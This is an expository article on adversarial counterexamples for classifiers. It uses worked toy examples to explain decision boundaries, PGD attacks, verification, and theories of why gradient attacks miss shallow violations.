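# Adversarial counterexamples near decision boundaries, and why gradient-based attacks miss them

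## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the search for counterexamples

An adversarial counterexample is an input that a machine-learning classifier mislabels even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier labels correctly. The best-known examples are images. *Lecture 11*, a set of MIT course notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Researchers search for such inputs with attacks, which are programs that change an input until the classifier errs. Most attacks use gradients to find the small change that would raise the classifier's error fastest, make that change and repeat. This is quick and usually works, but it can miss counterexamples, including some that lie a minute distance past the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes.

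### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier computes one number for each class, the class score (or logit), and predicts the class with the highest score. Take a small one that sorts loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will default. It uses two features, income x₁ and savings x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

- repay score = 2x₁ + 3x₂
- default score = 2.8 − x₁ − x₂

An applicant at (0.50, 0.50) scores 2.5 for repay and 1.8 for default, so the classifier predicts repayment. Suppose that this is right. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 0.7. For any input whose correct class is repay, it works out as

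margin = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8.

A positive margin means a correct answer, and a margin of zero or below violates the desired property. Counting a tie as a violation follows *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test networks. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie and the predicted class changes. In this example it is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.8. A deep network also has scores, margins and a boundary, but its boundary can bend.

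Distance depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures a change by the largest shift in any single feature, while the ℓ2 norm measures straight-line length. Moving the applicant to (0.40, 0.45) is a change of 0.10 in ℓ∞ and about 0.11 in ℓ2. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a permitted radius ε of a clean input. With ε = 0.15, the ℓ∞ ball around this applicant is a square with both features running from 0.35 to 0.65, while the ℓ2 ball would be a disc. A counterexample is any input inside the ball that the classifier gets wrong. This definition assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the ball. That is easier to accept for an invisible change to some pixels than for an applicant who has lost nearly a third of their savings.

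### What "close to the boundary" can mean

The phrase covers several distances, and they come apart even in this toy case.

The minimum distortion, d*, is the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Lowering both features by t reduces the margin by 3t + 4t = 7t, the most that any change of ℓ∞ size t can. The margin of 0.7 therefore reaches zero at t = 0.10, at the point (0.40, 0.40), so d* is 0.10 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the distance to the same boundary is 0.7/5 = 0.14, where 5 is the length of the vector (3, 4).

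Slack is ε minus d*, the distance the ball extends past the nearest boundary point. Here it is 0.05. Slack depends on the radius the tester picked, so the same classifier would have a slack of 0.001 with ε = 0.101.

Depth belongs to a particular counterexample. It is the distance from that counterexample back to the nearest correctly classified input, and it can never exceed the slack. Four inputs show how the distances differ under ℓ∞:

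| Input | Margin | Distance from the clean input | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.70 | 0 | none (correct) |
| (0.40, 0.40) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (0.35, 0.43) | −0.03 | 0.15 | about 0.004 |
| (0.35, 0.35) | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The point (0.35, 0.43) is as far from the clean applicant as the ball allows, but it is only 0.004 over the line.

### Projected gradient descent by hand

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the field's standard benchmark attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They also used it for adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on the perturbed inputs that PGD finds so that it learns to resist them.

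PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for two classes equals log(1 + e^(−margin)). Each step then applies

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ].

The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss changes with each feature. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each change, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π moves any feature that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value.

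The attack starts at a random point in the ball, say (0.58, 0.44), where the margin is 0.70 and the classifier is still right. The gradient of the loss there is about (−1.00, −1.33). Both entries are negative, so lowering either feature raises the loss. With α = 0.10, the sign step leads to (0.48, 0.34). Savings of 0.34 are outside the square, so the projection raises them to 0.35. The attack then checks whether it has succeeded. The margin at (0.48, 0.35) is 0.04, so the classifier still narrowly predicts repayment.

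At the new point the gradient is about (−1.47, −1.96), with the same signs as before. The second step leads to (0.38, 0.25), and the projection moves this to (0.38, 0.35). The margin is now −0.26, so the classifier predicts default. This point is a counterexample at distance 0.15 from the clean applicant, with a depth of about 0.037.

If the steps run out while the margin is still positive, the attack can restart from a new random point in the ball. Restarts make a difference on real networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel move by up to 0.3 and ran 40 steps of 0.01. Their adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 93.2% after one run per image and 90.4% after twenty runs of the same length, so a single run had missed counterexamples for nearly three images in a hundred. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive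 Boundary Attack*, a 2019 paper on a rival method, gives the usual reason, that restarts explore the input space more widely, and describes this as especially useful against networks trained for robustness.

Restarts don't help with the loan classifier. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every run reaches the corner (0.35, 0.35) given enough steps. The basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a given attack ends at a counterexample, is the whole square.

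### Searching a fixed ball, or searching for the smallest change

PGD looks for the highest loss inside a ball of fixed radius ε, while other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, uses this distinction to sort gradient attacks. PGD and its variant APGD have a fixed budget, while DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and Fast Minimum-Norm seek the minimum norm. The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls PGD a "minimum-confidence" attack, meaning confidence in the right label. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls attacks with the same aim "maximum-confidence", meaning confidence in the wrong label.

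A fixed-radius attack continues past the boundary towards wherever the loss is highest, and typically ends on the surface of the ball. A smallest-perturbation attack that works well ends just over the boundary, so the counterexample it returns has a depth near zero by design. This doesn't mean the counterexample was hard to find. In the loan example, (0.40, 0.40) has zero depth, but it is on the edge of a wide region of wrong answers, and a step into any part of that region succeeds. Shallowness matters only when the whole region of wrong answers inside the ball is shallow.

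The Fast Minimum-Norm paper points out that one set of results from a smallest-perturbation attack gives the accuracy under attack for every ε, since one can pick the radius afterwards and count the perturbations that fit within it. A fixed-radius attack can produce the same results with more work. Cinà and colleagues double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one radius that fails and one that succeeds, then bisect between them. On the loan classifier, the attack succeeds at 0.15, fails at 0.075, succeeds at 0.1125 and fails at 0.094, as the search closes in on 0.10.

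The search returns an upper bound on d*, and how tight that bound is depends on the attack inside the loop. Nobody comparing attacks on real networks knows the true d*, so Cinà and colleagues instead use the smallest perturbation that any of their attacks found. Even the choice of software matters a great deal by this measure. They ran the ℓ2 version of PGD from five code libraries on one classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 set), and the scores ranged from 19.5% to 68.9%, where 100% means matching the smallest known perturbation on every image.

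### Attacking and verifying

An attack can fail because its code is poor or because it had too few steps, but it can also fail when nothing is wrong with it. For example, we can change the loan classifier so that the default score is 2.4 − x₁ − x₂. The straight boundary now lies just outside the square, and the lowest margin on the square is 0.05, at the corner (0.35, 0.35). We then add a pocket, a tiny square 0.02 wide and centred on (0.60, 0.45), inside which the margin dips below zero. From almost any start, PGD with the step size used above drifts to the corner, stops at a margin of 0.05 and finds no counterexample. Only a start inside the pocket can succeed, so the basin of attraction has shrunk from the whole ball to at most 1/225 of it. Yet the clean applicant is only about 0.09 from a wrong answer.

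A single input is enough to show that a counterexample exists, and anyone can check it by running the classifier, but showing that none exists requires an argument that covers every input in the ball. Failed attack runs can't replace that argument, however many there are, because they test only finitely many inputs. Without its pocket, the changed classifier has no counterexample in the square, because no perturbation there can lower the margin by more than 7 × 0.15 = 1.05, and the clean applicant's margin is 1.10. This proves that the margin stays at or above 0.05 throughout the square. The attack also ended at a margin of 0.05, but it followed only one path through the square. With the pocket in place, the margin is no longer linear and the proof no longer holds, yet the attack's result is unchanged.

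A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that no counterexample exists or returns one. Under a time limit, it leaves some cases undecided. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier that encodes the network exactly as an optimisation problem. Incomplete verifiers use an outer approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball and some that it cannot. If this larger set contains no wrong answer, no counterexample exists in the ball. Otherwise, the question stays open. A verifier that can decide whether a counterexample exists within a given radius can also find d* by bisection, with each step based on a proof or an actual counterexample.

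In practice the two kinds of program work together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong result. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD first, then attempts a proof, and returns "unknown" if neither works. Another entry, SobolBox, samples and optimises, and can declare that a property holds when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its own description accurately calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", since they show only that the search found no counterexample.

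Even without bugs, a proof can be wrong about the shallowest violations, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input extremely close to the boundary may be classified differently depending on the software that runs the network. The organisers give full points to a counterexample that holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, but they do not let it overturn another tool's proof.

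### The question

Mądry and colleagues had reason to trust PGD. For individual images, they ran it from 100,000 random starts, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist, but argued that gradient methods seem unlikely to find them.

Zhou and colleagues later trained networks to contain such points. Neither PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor AutoAttack, a package of several strong attacks, found any of their 206 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where they measured it, the mean depth was 0.00026 (with ε = 0.5) and 0.00073 (with ε = 0.2), and they concluded that these counterexamples are hard to find because they lie so near the boundary. "Near" can only mean shallow here, since they placed every planted point at 98% or more of the permitted distance from its clean input.

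Closeness to the decision boundary does not obviously explain why gradient-based attacks miss counterexamples. A nearby boundary should help an attack, because a small d* means a short distance to travel and the margin only has to fall from slightly above zero to slightly below it. Shallow regions may be hard to find because they are also small, with tiny basins of attraction. Alternatively, the training that hides a counterexample may also turn the gradients away from it, in which case the small depth would be a by-product of training rather than the reason the attack fails.

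## Theories of why decision boundaries pass close to correctly classified inputs

Whether a nearby boundary helps an attack depends on why it is near. Theorists have offered several explanations for a small d*, and these imply very different arrangements of errors around a clean input, from one wide region to many tiny, scattered ones.

The earliest guess was that errors are scattered throughout the input space. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, among the first to report the problem in deep networks, compared the errors to the rational numbers among the reals, because a random test almost never hits one, yet there is one close to every input. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classification rule.

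### Many small changes in a nearly linear model

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that networks are too linear. They assume that a network behaves much like a linear classifier around any input. Designers favour components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easy to train.

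For a linear classifier the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. The margin at x is w·x + b, and a perturbation η changes it by w·η. If η can have norm at most r, the margin can fall by at most r‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·η over all η of norm 1. The margin reaches zero when r‖w‖\* equals the margin, so

d* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*.

The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because the most damaging change moves every feature by the full r in whichever direction lowers the margin. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. For the loan classifier, with weights 3 and 4, the dual norm is 7 for ℓ∞ and 5 for ℓ2, which gives the distances of 0.10 and 0.14 found earlier.

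The ℓ1 norm of the weights grows with the number of inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 and the margin is 0.5. With 10 inputs, the absolute weights add up to 1 and d* is 0.5, which is half the input range if inputs run from 0 to 1. With 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour photograph, they add up to 307.2 and d* is 0.0016, less than half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing because its effects on different inputs mostly cancel. If each of the 3,072 values moves by 0.0016 in a random direction, the margin typically changes by about 0.009.

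The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows from this. It takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%. They also followed one digit along its gradient-sign direction and found a continuous stretch of wrong answers. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that input space is not full of tiny pockets of error.

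Tanay and Griffin object mainly that the argument holds the margin fixed while the number of inputs grows. If weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, w·x grows too. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to get 99% of the digits misclassified rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the change was no less visible at the larger size. They also built a problem with no adversarial examples, in which the left half of each image is noise and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, so moving an image to the boundary requires turning its right half grey.

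The formula for d* survives this objection, but the conclusion about large inputs depends on how the margin grows with the number of inputs n. Here are the distances for weights of ±0.1:

| Inputs | Growth of the margin | Margin | d* under ℓ∞ | d* under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (starting case) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| 3,072 | none | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.09 |
| 3,072 | in proportion to √n | 8.8 | 0.029 | 1.58 |
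| 3,072 | in proportion to n | 153.6 | 0.5 | 27.7 |

Enlarging a picture copies each pixel's contribution, so the margin grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n, and the attacker gains nothing. The margin grows like √n instead when the terms of w·x have random signs and largely cancel. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary then stays constant while the input's ℓ2 norm grows, so the boundary is close relative to the size of the input.

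*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation's assumption that networks are nearly linear. A ReLU network consists of many exactly linear pieces joined together, and the paper reports that images and their FGSM counterparts lie on different pieces. It also reports that the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because the number of pieces crossed doesn't show how much the gradient changes between them. A network can be nearly linear along a path that crosses many pieces if the gradient changes little overall.

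### A boundary tilted away from the data

Tanay and Griffin's explanation is based on the fact that data vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose two classes lie on a horizontal axis, one at −1 and the other at +1, with no vertical spread. A vertical boundary through zero separates them and is at distance 1 from both. If the boundary is rotated about zero by an angle θ of less than 90 degrees, every input stays on its correct side, but its distance from the boundary falls to cos θ, which is 0.017 at 89 degrees. The classifier's accuracy is still perfect, but the nearest misclassified point to each input is now very close and lies almost directly above or below it, where there are no data.

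Real data vary at least slightly in every direction, so a tilt costs some accuracy, though it can be very little. Tanay and Griffin work out a case with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. If the boundary's tilt goes from 9 to 81 degrees, the share of inputs that change class is

(1/π) · [arctan(0.001 · tan 81°) − arctan(0.001 · tan 9°)],

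or about 0.2%. The typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was. Digits show the same effect. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, placed a flat boundary across a low-variance direction of MNIST so that it cut off only 0.01% of the data. The average ℓ2 distance to it was 0.084.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt of a decision boundary to overfitting. A classifier can use a low-variance direction to classify a few awkward training examples correctly. They found strong tilts in linear classifiers trained with little regularisation (a penalty on large weights). With heavy regularisation, the boundary moved towards the one that bisects the line between the two class averages.

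The weakness of this account is that its mathematics covers only flat boundaries, while its target is deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends it to them with the idea that adversarial training removes the tilt, but offers this only as a conjecture. A more recent theorem gives partial support. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, take the linear function that a network computes around a training input x and measure how far that function's boundary is from x. Write w for the difference between the gradients of the correct score and a rival score, β for the difference between their constant terms, and φ for the angle between w and x. The ℓ2 distance is then

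(w·x + β) / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ cos φ + β/‖w‖.

If β/‖w‖ can be at most λ, the distance is largest when φ is zero, meaning the gradient points along the input. Any gradient component perpendicular to the input brings the boundary closer, as a tilt does. The theorem doesn't establish this for deep networks, because it assumes that one linear piece covers all of input space. Its ideal direction also differs from Tanay and Griffin's, which runs between the class averages.

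### Concentration of measure

Concentration of measure would put errors close to most inputs for any classifier, provided the data are spread widely enough, whereas tilting is a fault in a particular classifier. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Nearly every point on the sphere is therefore close to any given hemisphere, and by a classical isoperimetric inequality, the same is true of any region that covers half the sphere, whatever its shape.

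Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this into a theorem about any classifier on the unit sphere in n dimensions. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the sphere. The other labels cover at least half. Widen their region by ε, and it covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

of the surface. An input of the chosen class is safe only if it lies in what remains. If the class has a density at most V times the uniform density, a random member is safe with probability at most V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2). Take V = 1 and ε = 0.1. With n = 10 this limit is about 60%, and with n = 3,072 it is about one in seven million.

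Gilmer and colleagues relate a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Their data lie on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, this average distance is greatest when the errors form a cap at one end. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so the edge of the cap is about Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This height is roughly the greatest possible average distance to an error. In 500 dimensions it is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the distance.

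In experiments by Gilmer and colleagues, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million random ones, yet PGD found errors without leaving the sphere, at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Sixty networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, all had average distances to errors close to the largest theoretically possible for their error rates. In fewer than 100 dimensions, PGD eventually found no errors, though Gilmer and colleagues note that this doesn't show there were none.

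A similar argument works around a single image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which half-spaces grow least among sets of equal probability when all points within a fixed distance are added. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of copies of a photograph with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each of its 3,072 values. At least half of the noisy copies must then be within an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 of an error, although the noise itself has a typical ℓ2 length of 5.5.

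These theorems do not guarantee nearby errors in every case. One of Gilmer and colleagues' networks, with a quadratic activation and unlimited training data, learned a perfect boundary and so made no errors. On the cube, which contains real images, Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee is useful for ℓ2 but empty for the small ℓ∞ changes that most attacks use. They also show that high dimension alone does not bring errors closer. If every MNIST pixel is replaced with a b×b block of identical pixels, the best achievable ℓ2 distance to an error grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the image's ℓ2 norm. The enlarged digits occupy a minute part of their space, so V is enormous and the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. In their tests, CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to nearly the same number of values, which they attribute to the photographs being more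 varied.

The strongest evidence against the concentration explanation comes from Gilmer and colleagues themselves. They constructed an error set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. Even allowing for the slightly lower error rate, concentration would permit boundaries about five times as far away as those of trained networks. For digits, at least, something other than geometry makes the boundary pass so close to the data.

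### A boundary that clings to the data

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) attribute this closeness to how deep networks train. They assume that natural images lie on or near a surface (a manifold) with perhaps ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. In their illustration, images form a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue classes laid out like a chessboard. The boundary of the network they trained ran almost flat along the sheet, dipping just under the red squares and rising just over the blue ones, instead of forming vertical walls between them.

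In this explanation, training has two phases. A new network's boundary is in a random position, say well above the sheet, where it puts every example beneath it in the same class. Training moves the boundary down towards the examples the network misclassifies and leaves it alone over the others. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training moves it up. Most of the movement is therefore towards the sheet, and the boundary soon lies close to it. In the second, slower phase, shallow dents form in the boundary around the examples. The depth of a dent is d*, and it can stay small because the network develops a steep gradient at right angles to the sheet, which lets it classify an example confidently even a short distance from the boundary.

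This would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. The shortest way across the boundary is off the sheet, and a random direction at right angles to the sheet spreads a change thinly over all the pixels. More important here, the theory holds that the network confidently labels vast regions above and below the sheet, so an attack that leaves a dent in the right direction enters a large region of wrong answers. Shamir and colleagues think adversarial training deepens the dents until the shortest way across the boundary runs partly along the sheet.

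They argue intuitively, comparing training to hammer blows on a sheet of soft metal, and support the argument with experiments on synthetic and natural images, but they do not derive the two phases from the equations of training. In the two-spheres data, PGD found nearby errors while staying on the data surface, so such errors need not lie off it. Walker and colleagues argue that small datasets and discrete problems such as modular addition have too few examples to trace a data surface, so the concept does not apply to them. They also class tabular data as sparse, so the dent explanation may not carry over from photographs to loan applications.

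Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, accept that adversarial training flattens dents, and ask what shape the regions of misclassified inputs near an image have. Random noise should move a perturbed image back out of these regions if they are thin filaments, but usually won't if they are compact balls. Adding noise during training and testing raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack from 0.2% to 25.5%, which would fit filaments. But training with noise also moves the boundary, and noise makes gradients unreliable. Accuracy was only 12.0% against an attack designed for randomised defences, so part of the gain probably came from weakening the first attack.

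### Random networks, where one gradient step is enough

The clearest theorems concern networks that nobody has trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x),

whose sign is the predicted class. There are k hidden units, each with a random weight vector wᵢ of length about 1 and a random sign aᵢ, and ψ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. The input x has n values and length √n.

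With high probability, |f(x)| is at most a modest constant, because k terms with random signs add up to about √k and the factor in front of the sum cancels this. The length of the gradient is also roughly constant. For a smooth ψ, the curvature is about 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so the gradient hardly changes unless x moves a distance comparable to its own length. A step of constant length along the gradient therefore changes f almost as it would in a linear model. Bubeck and colleagues make this precise with a bound that holds for nearly any function. If the linear prediction for a step along the gradient is a change of η in f, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of that step.

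For example, let f(x) = 0.8 with a gradient of length 0.7, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most 10% nearby. A step of length 1.43 against the gradient should lower f by 1, to −0.2. The 10% change in the gradient can shift this result by at most 0.1 either way, so f ends between −0.3 and −0.1 and the class changes. With 3,072 components, x has length 55, so the step is 2.6% of the length of x.

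The ReLU needs a separate proof because its slope jumps at zero. Even a short step switches many units on or off and so crosses many linear pieces, but the jumps largely average out and the overall gradient stays nearly the same. At least in random networks, the function can therefore stay nearly linear across many pieces.

According to Bubeck and colleagues, Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that several steps of gradient descent find adversarial examples in random ReLU networks with far fewer hidden units than inputs, and in deeper ones whose layers get progressively narrower. Bubeck and colleagues needed only one step, and their result covers ReLU networks with somewhat more hidden units than inputs, up to a limit just short of exponential in a power of n. This left open widths close to the number of inputs and exponential widths. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General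 Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider range of activation functions, again with a step that becomes negligible relative to the input as the network grows. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) studies deeper networks.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), the latest of these results, covers random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width. It derives the errors from an isoperimetric inequality on the group of rotations, which connects the random-network results to concentration of measure. The proof establishes that a nearby error exists but, unlike Bubeck and colleagues' proof, doesn't show how to find one.

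In these networks, the gradient is large relative to the score and stays nearly constant over the distance to the boundary. As a result, the boundary is close to almost every input, and a single gradient step crosses it. A counterexample's closeness to the clean input therefore can't by itself explain why an attack misses it.

Results about random networks do not necessarily carry over to trained ones, particularly after adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step is not enough to fool such networks, that several steps often are, and that theory has yet to explain the difference.

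Their bound does show that a gradient attack can miss a nearby error only if the gradient changes over a distance about as short as d* itself. If a step 25% longer than the linear prediction leaves the class unchanged, then somewhere within that distance the gradient must differ from its starting value by at least a fifth of its original length. The gradient must also change if the boundary is closer than the linear prediction. In the changed loan classifier, for example, the linear prediction from the clean applicant is 0.157, but the edge of the pocket is only 0.09 away.

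## The mathematics of shallow violations and gradient search

A gradient attack can miss an error with a small d* only if the gradient changes on the way to it. Zhou and colleagues, however, attribute PGD's failure on their planted counterexamples to a small depth, not a small d*. We can test this explanation with small worked examples in which we change either a counterexample's depth or its surroundings and keep the other fixed.

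### The slack limits the depth

No counterexample in the perturbation ball can be deeper than the slack, ε − d*. To prove this, let x₀ be the clean input and x′ any counterexample in the ball. The margin is positive at x₀ and zero or negative at x′. A network's scores change continuously, so the margin must reach zero somewhere on the straight line from x₀ to x′. Let a be the first point where it does.

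Since a tie counts as a violation, a is at least d* from x₀. The line from x₀ to x′ is at most ε long because x′ lies in the ball, so a is at most ε − d* from x′. The classifier is still right just before a, so the distance from x′ to the correctly classified region is also at most ε − d*. The argument works in any norm, since distances along a straight line add up. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, uses the same step to show that if two inputs have different labels, their distances to the boundary add up to no more than the distance between them.

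A limit on depth also limits how wrong the scores can be. Let L be the steepest rate at which the margin changes anywhere in the ball (its local Lipschitz constant). The margin is zero at a, so at x′ it can't be lower than −L(ε − d*). For the loan classifier under ℓ∞, L is 7 and the slack ε − d* is 0.05, so the margin can't be lower than −0.35. The corner (0.35, 0.35) has exactly this margin, and its depth equals the slack.

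*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states a related fact for two classes: if L is 1, the gap between the scores never exceeds the distance to the boundary. More generally, a counterexample with a margin of −0.01 has a depth of at least 0.01/L. But a margin barely below zero is no evidence that a counterexample is close to the boundary in input space. If we multiply every score of the loan classifier by 0.001, the corner's margin becomes −0.00035, but its depth is still 0.05 and every prediction stays the same.

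With ε = 0.101, none of the loan classifier's counterexamples is more than 0.001 deep, but PGD finds one from every start. The bound can be very loose. The pocket in the changed loan classifier is 0.02 wide, so no point in it is more than 0.01 deep, although the slack is 0.06.

### A region too small to find by chance

Shallow violations can occupy an absurdly small share of the ball. Take a linear margin with n inputs whose weights all have the same size w. Each feature has one direction that lowers the margin, and moving all of them by ε in those directions leads to the worst corner of the ℓ∞ ball. The margin there is −nws, where s is the slack. Now let uᵢ be how far feature i moves back from the corner, which can be anything from 0 to 2ε. The margin rises by w for each unit of this movement, so the classifier is wrong as long as

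u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ ns.

In two dimensions this region is a triangle in the corner of a square, and in three it is a tetrahedron in the corner of a cube. Its edges along the sides of the ball have length ns, so its volume is (ns)ⁿ/n!. The volume of the ball is (2ε)ⁿ. The violating share of the ball is therefore

(ns/2ε)ⁿ / n!,

provided that ns is at most 2ε. This is the case in which the boundary separates one corner of a cube from all the others, and *Shallow sections of the hypercube* (2021) notes it as a special case of a more general formula. When ns is larger, the region would stick out of the ball. Marichal and Mossinghoff (2008), in *Slices, slabs, and sections of the unit hypercube*, prove a formula that covers this case and unequal weights too. It subtracts the parts that stick out, adds back whatever it has subtracted twice, and so on. *The Volume of the Trace-Nonnegative Polytope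 via the Irwin-Hall Distribution* (2015) treats such a volume as a probability, namely the chance that a sum of uniform random numbers falls on one side of a threshold.

These are the violating shares for equal weights:

| Slack | 2 inputs | 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02ε | 0.02% | 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 0.08ε | 0.32% | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 0.5ε | 12.5% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ε (boundary passes through the clean input) | 50% | 50% |

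With 25 inputs and a slack of 0.02ε, ns/2ε is 0.25, and the share is 0.25²⁵/25!. A computer that tested a billion random points a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in 40 trillion of hitting the region. Even with the boundary halfway to the edge of the ball, only about 4 random points in a million are wrong. With the boundary still halfway but 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a small colour photograph, the share is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

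These figures depend much more on how many inputs affect the margin than on the slack. If the margin depends on just one of the 25 inputs, a slack of 0.02ε makes 1% of the ball wrong, even though d*, the slack and the greatest depth are unchanged. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) measures this with the effective gradient dimension, which is larger when the margin's sensitivity is spread over more inputs.

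### Why the gradient finds it anyway

When the margin is linear, one sign-gradient step of size ε from the clean input reaches the worst corner of the ball. A run from a random start has to move each feature by at most 2ε, so with steps of 0.1ε it reaches the same corner within 20 steps. The basin of attraction is therefore the entire ball, even though the counterexamples fill only 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ of its volume, too little for random sampling to find in practice.

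Tjeng and colleagues point out that PGD succeeds exactly when its starting point lies in the basin of attraction of some counterexample, so its success rate from a single random start is the share of the ball that these basins cover. They expected a small d* to mean more wrong answers in the ball and so larger basins, and in their tests PGD did succeed less often as d* approached ε. But in the linear case the basin is more than 10⁴⁰ times as large as the region of wrong answers, and it doesn't shrink when that region shrinks. A drop in PGD's success must therefore involve something besides the shrinking of that region.

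Gradients also work on curved margins if the margins bend slowly enough, as they do in random two-layer networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows the same for convolutional networks using three conditions: the score is small, its gradient is not too small, and the gradient changes little over the distance to the boundary.

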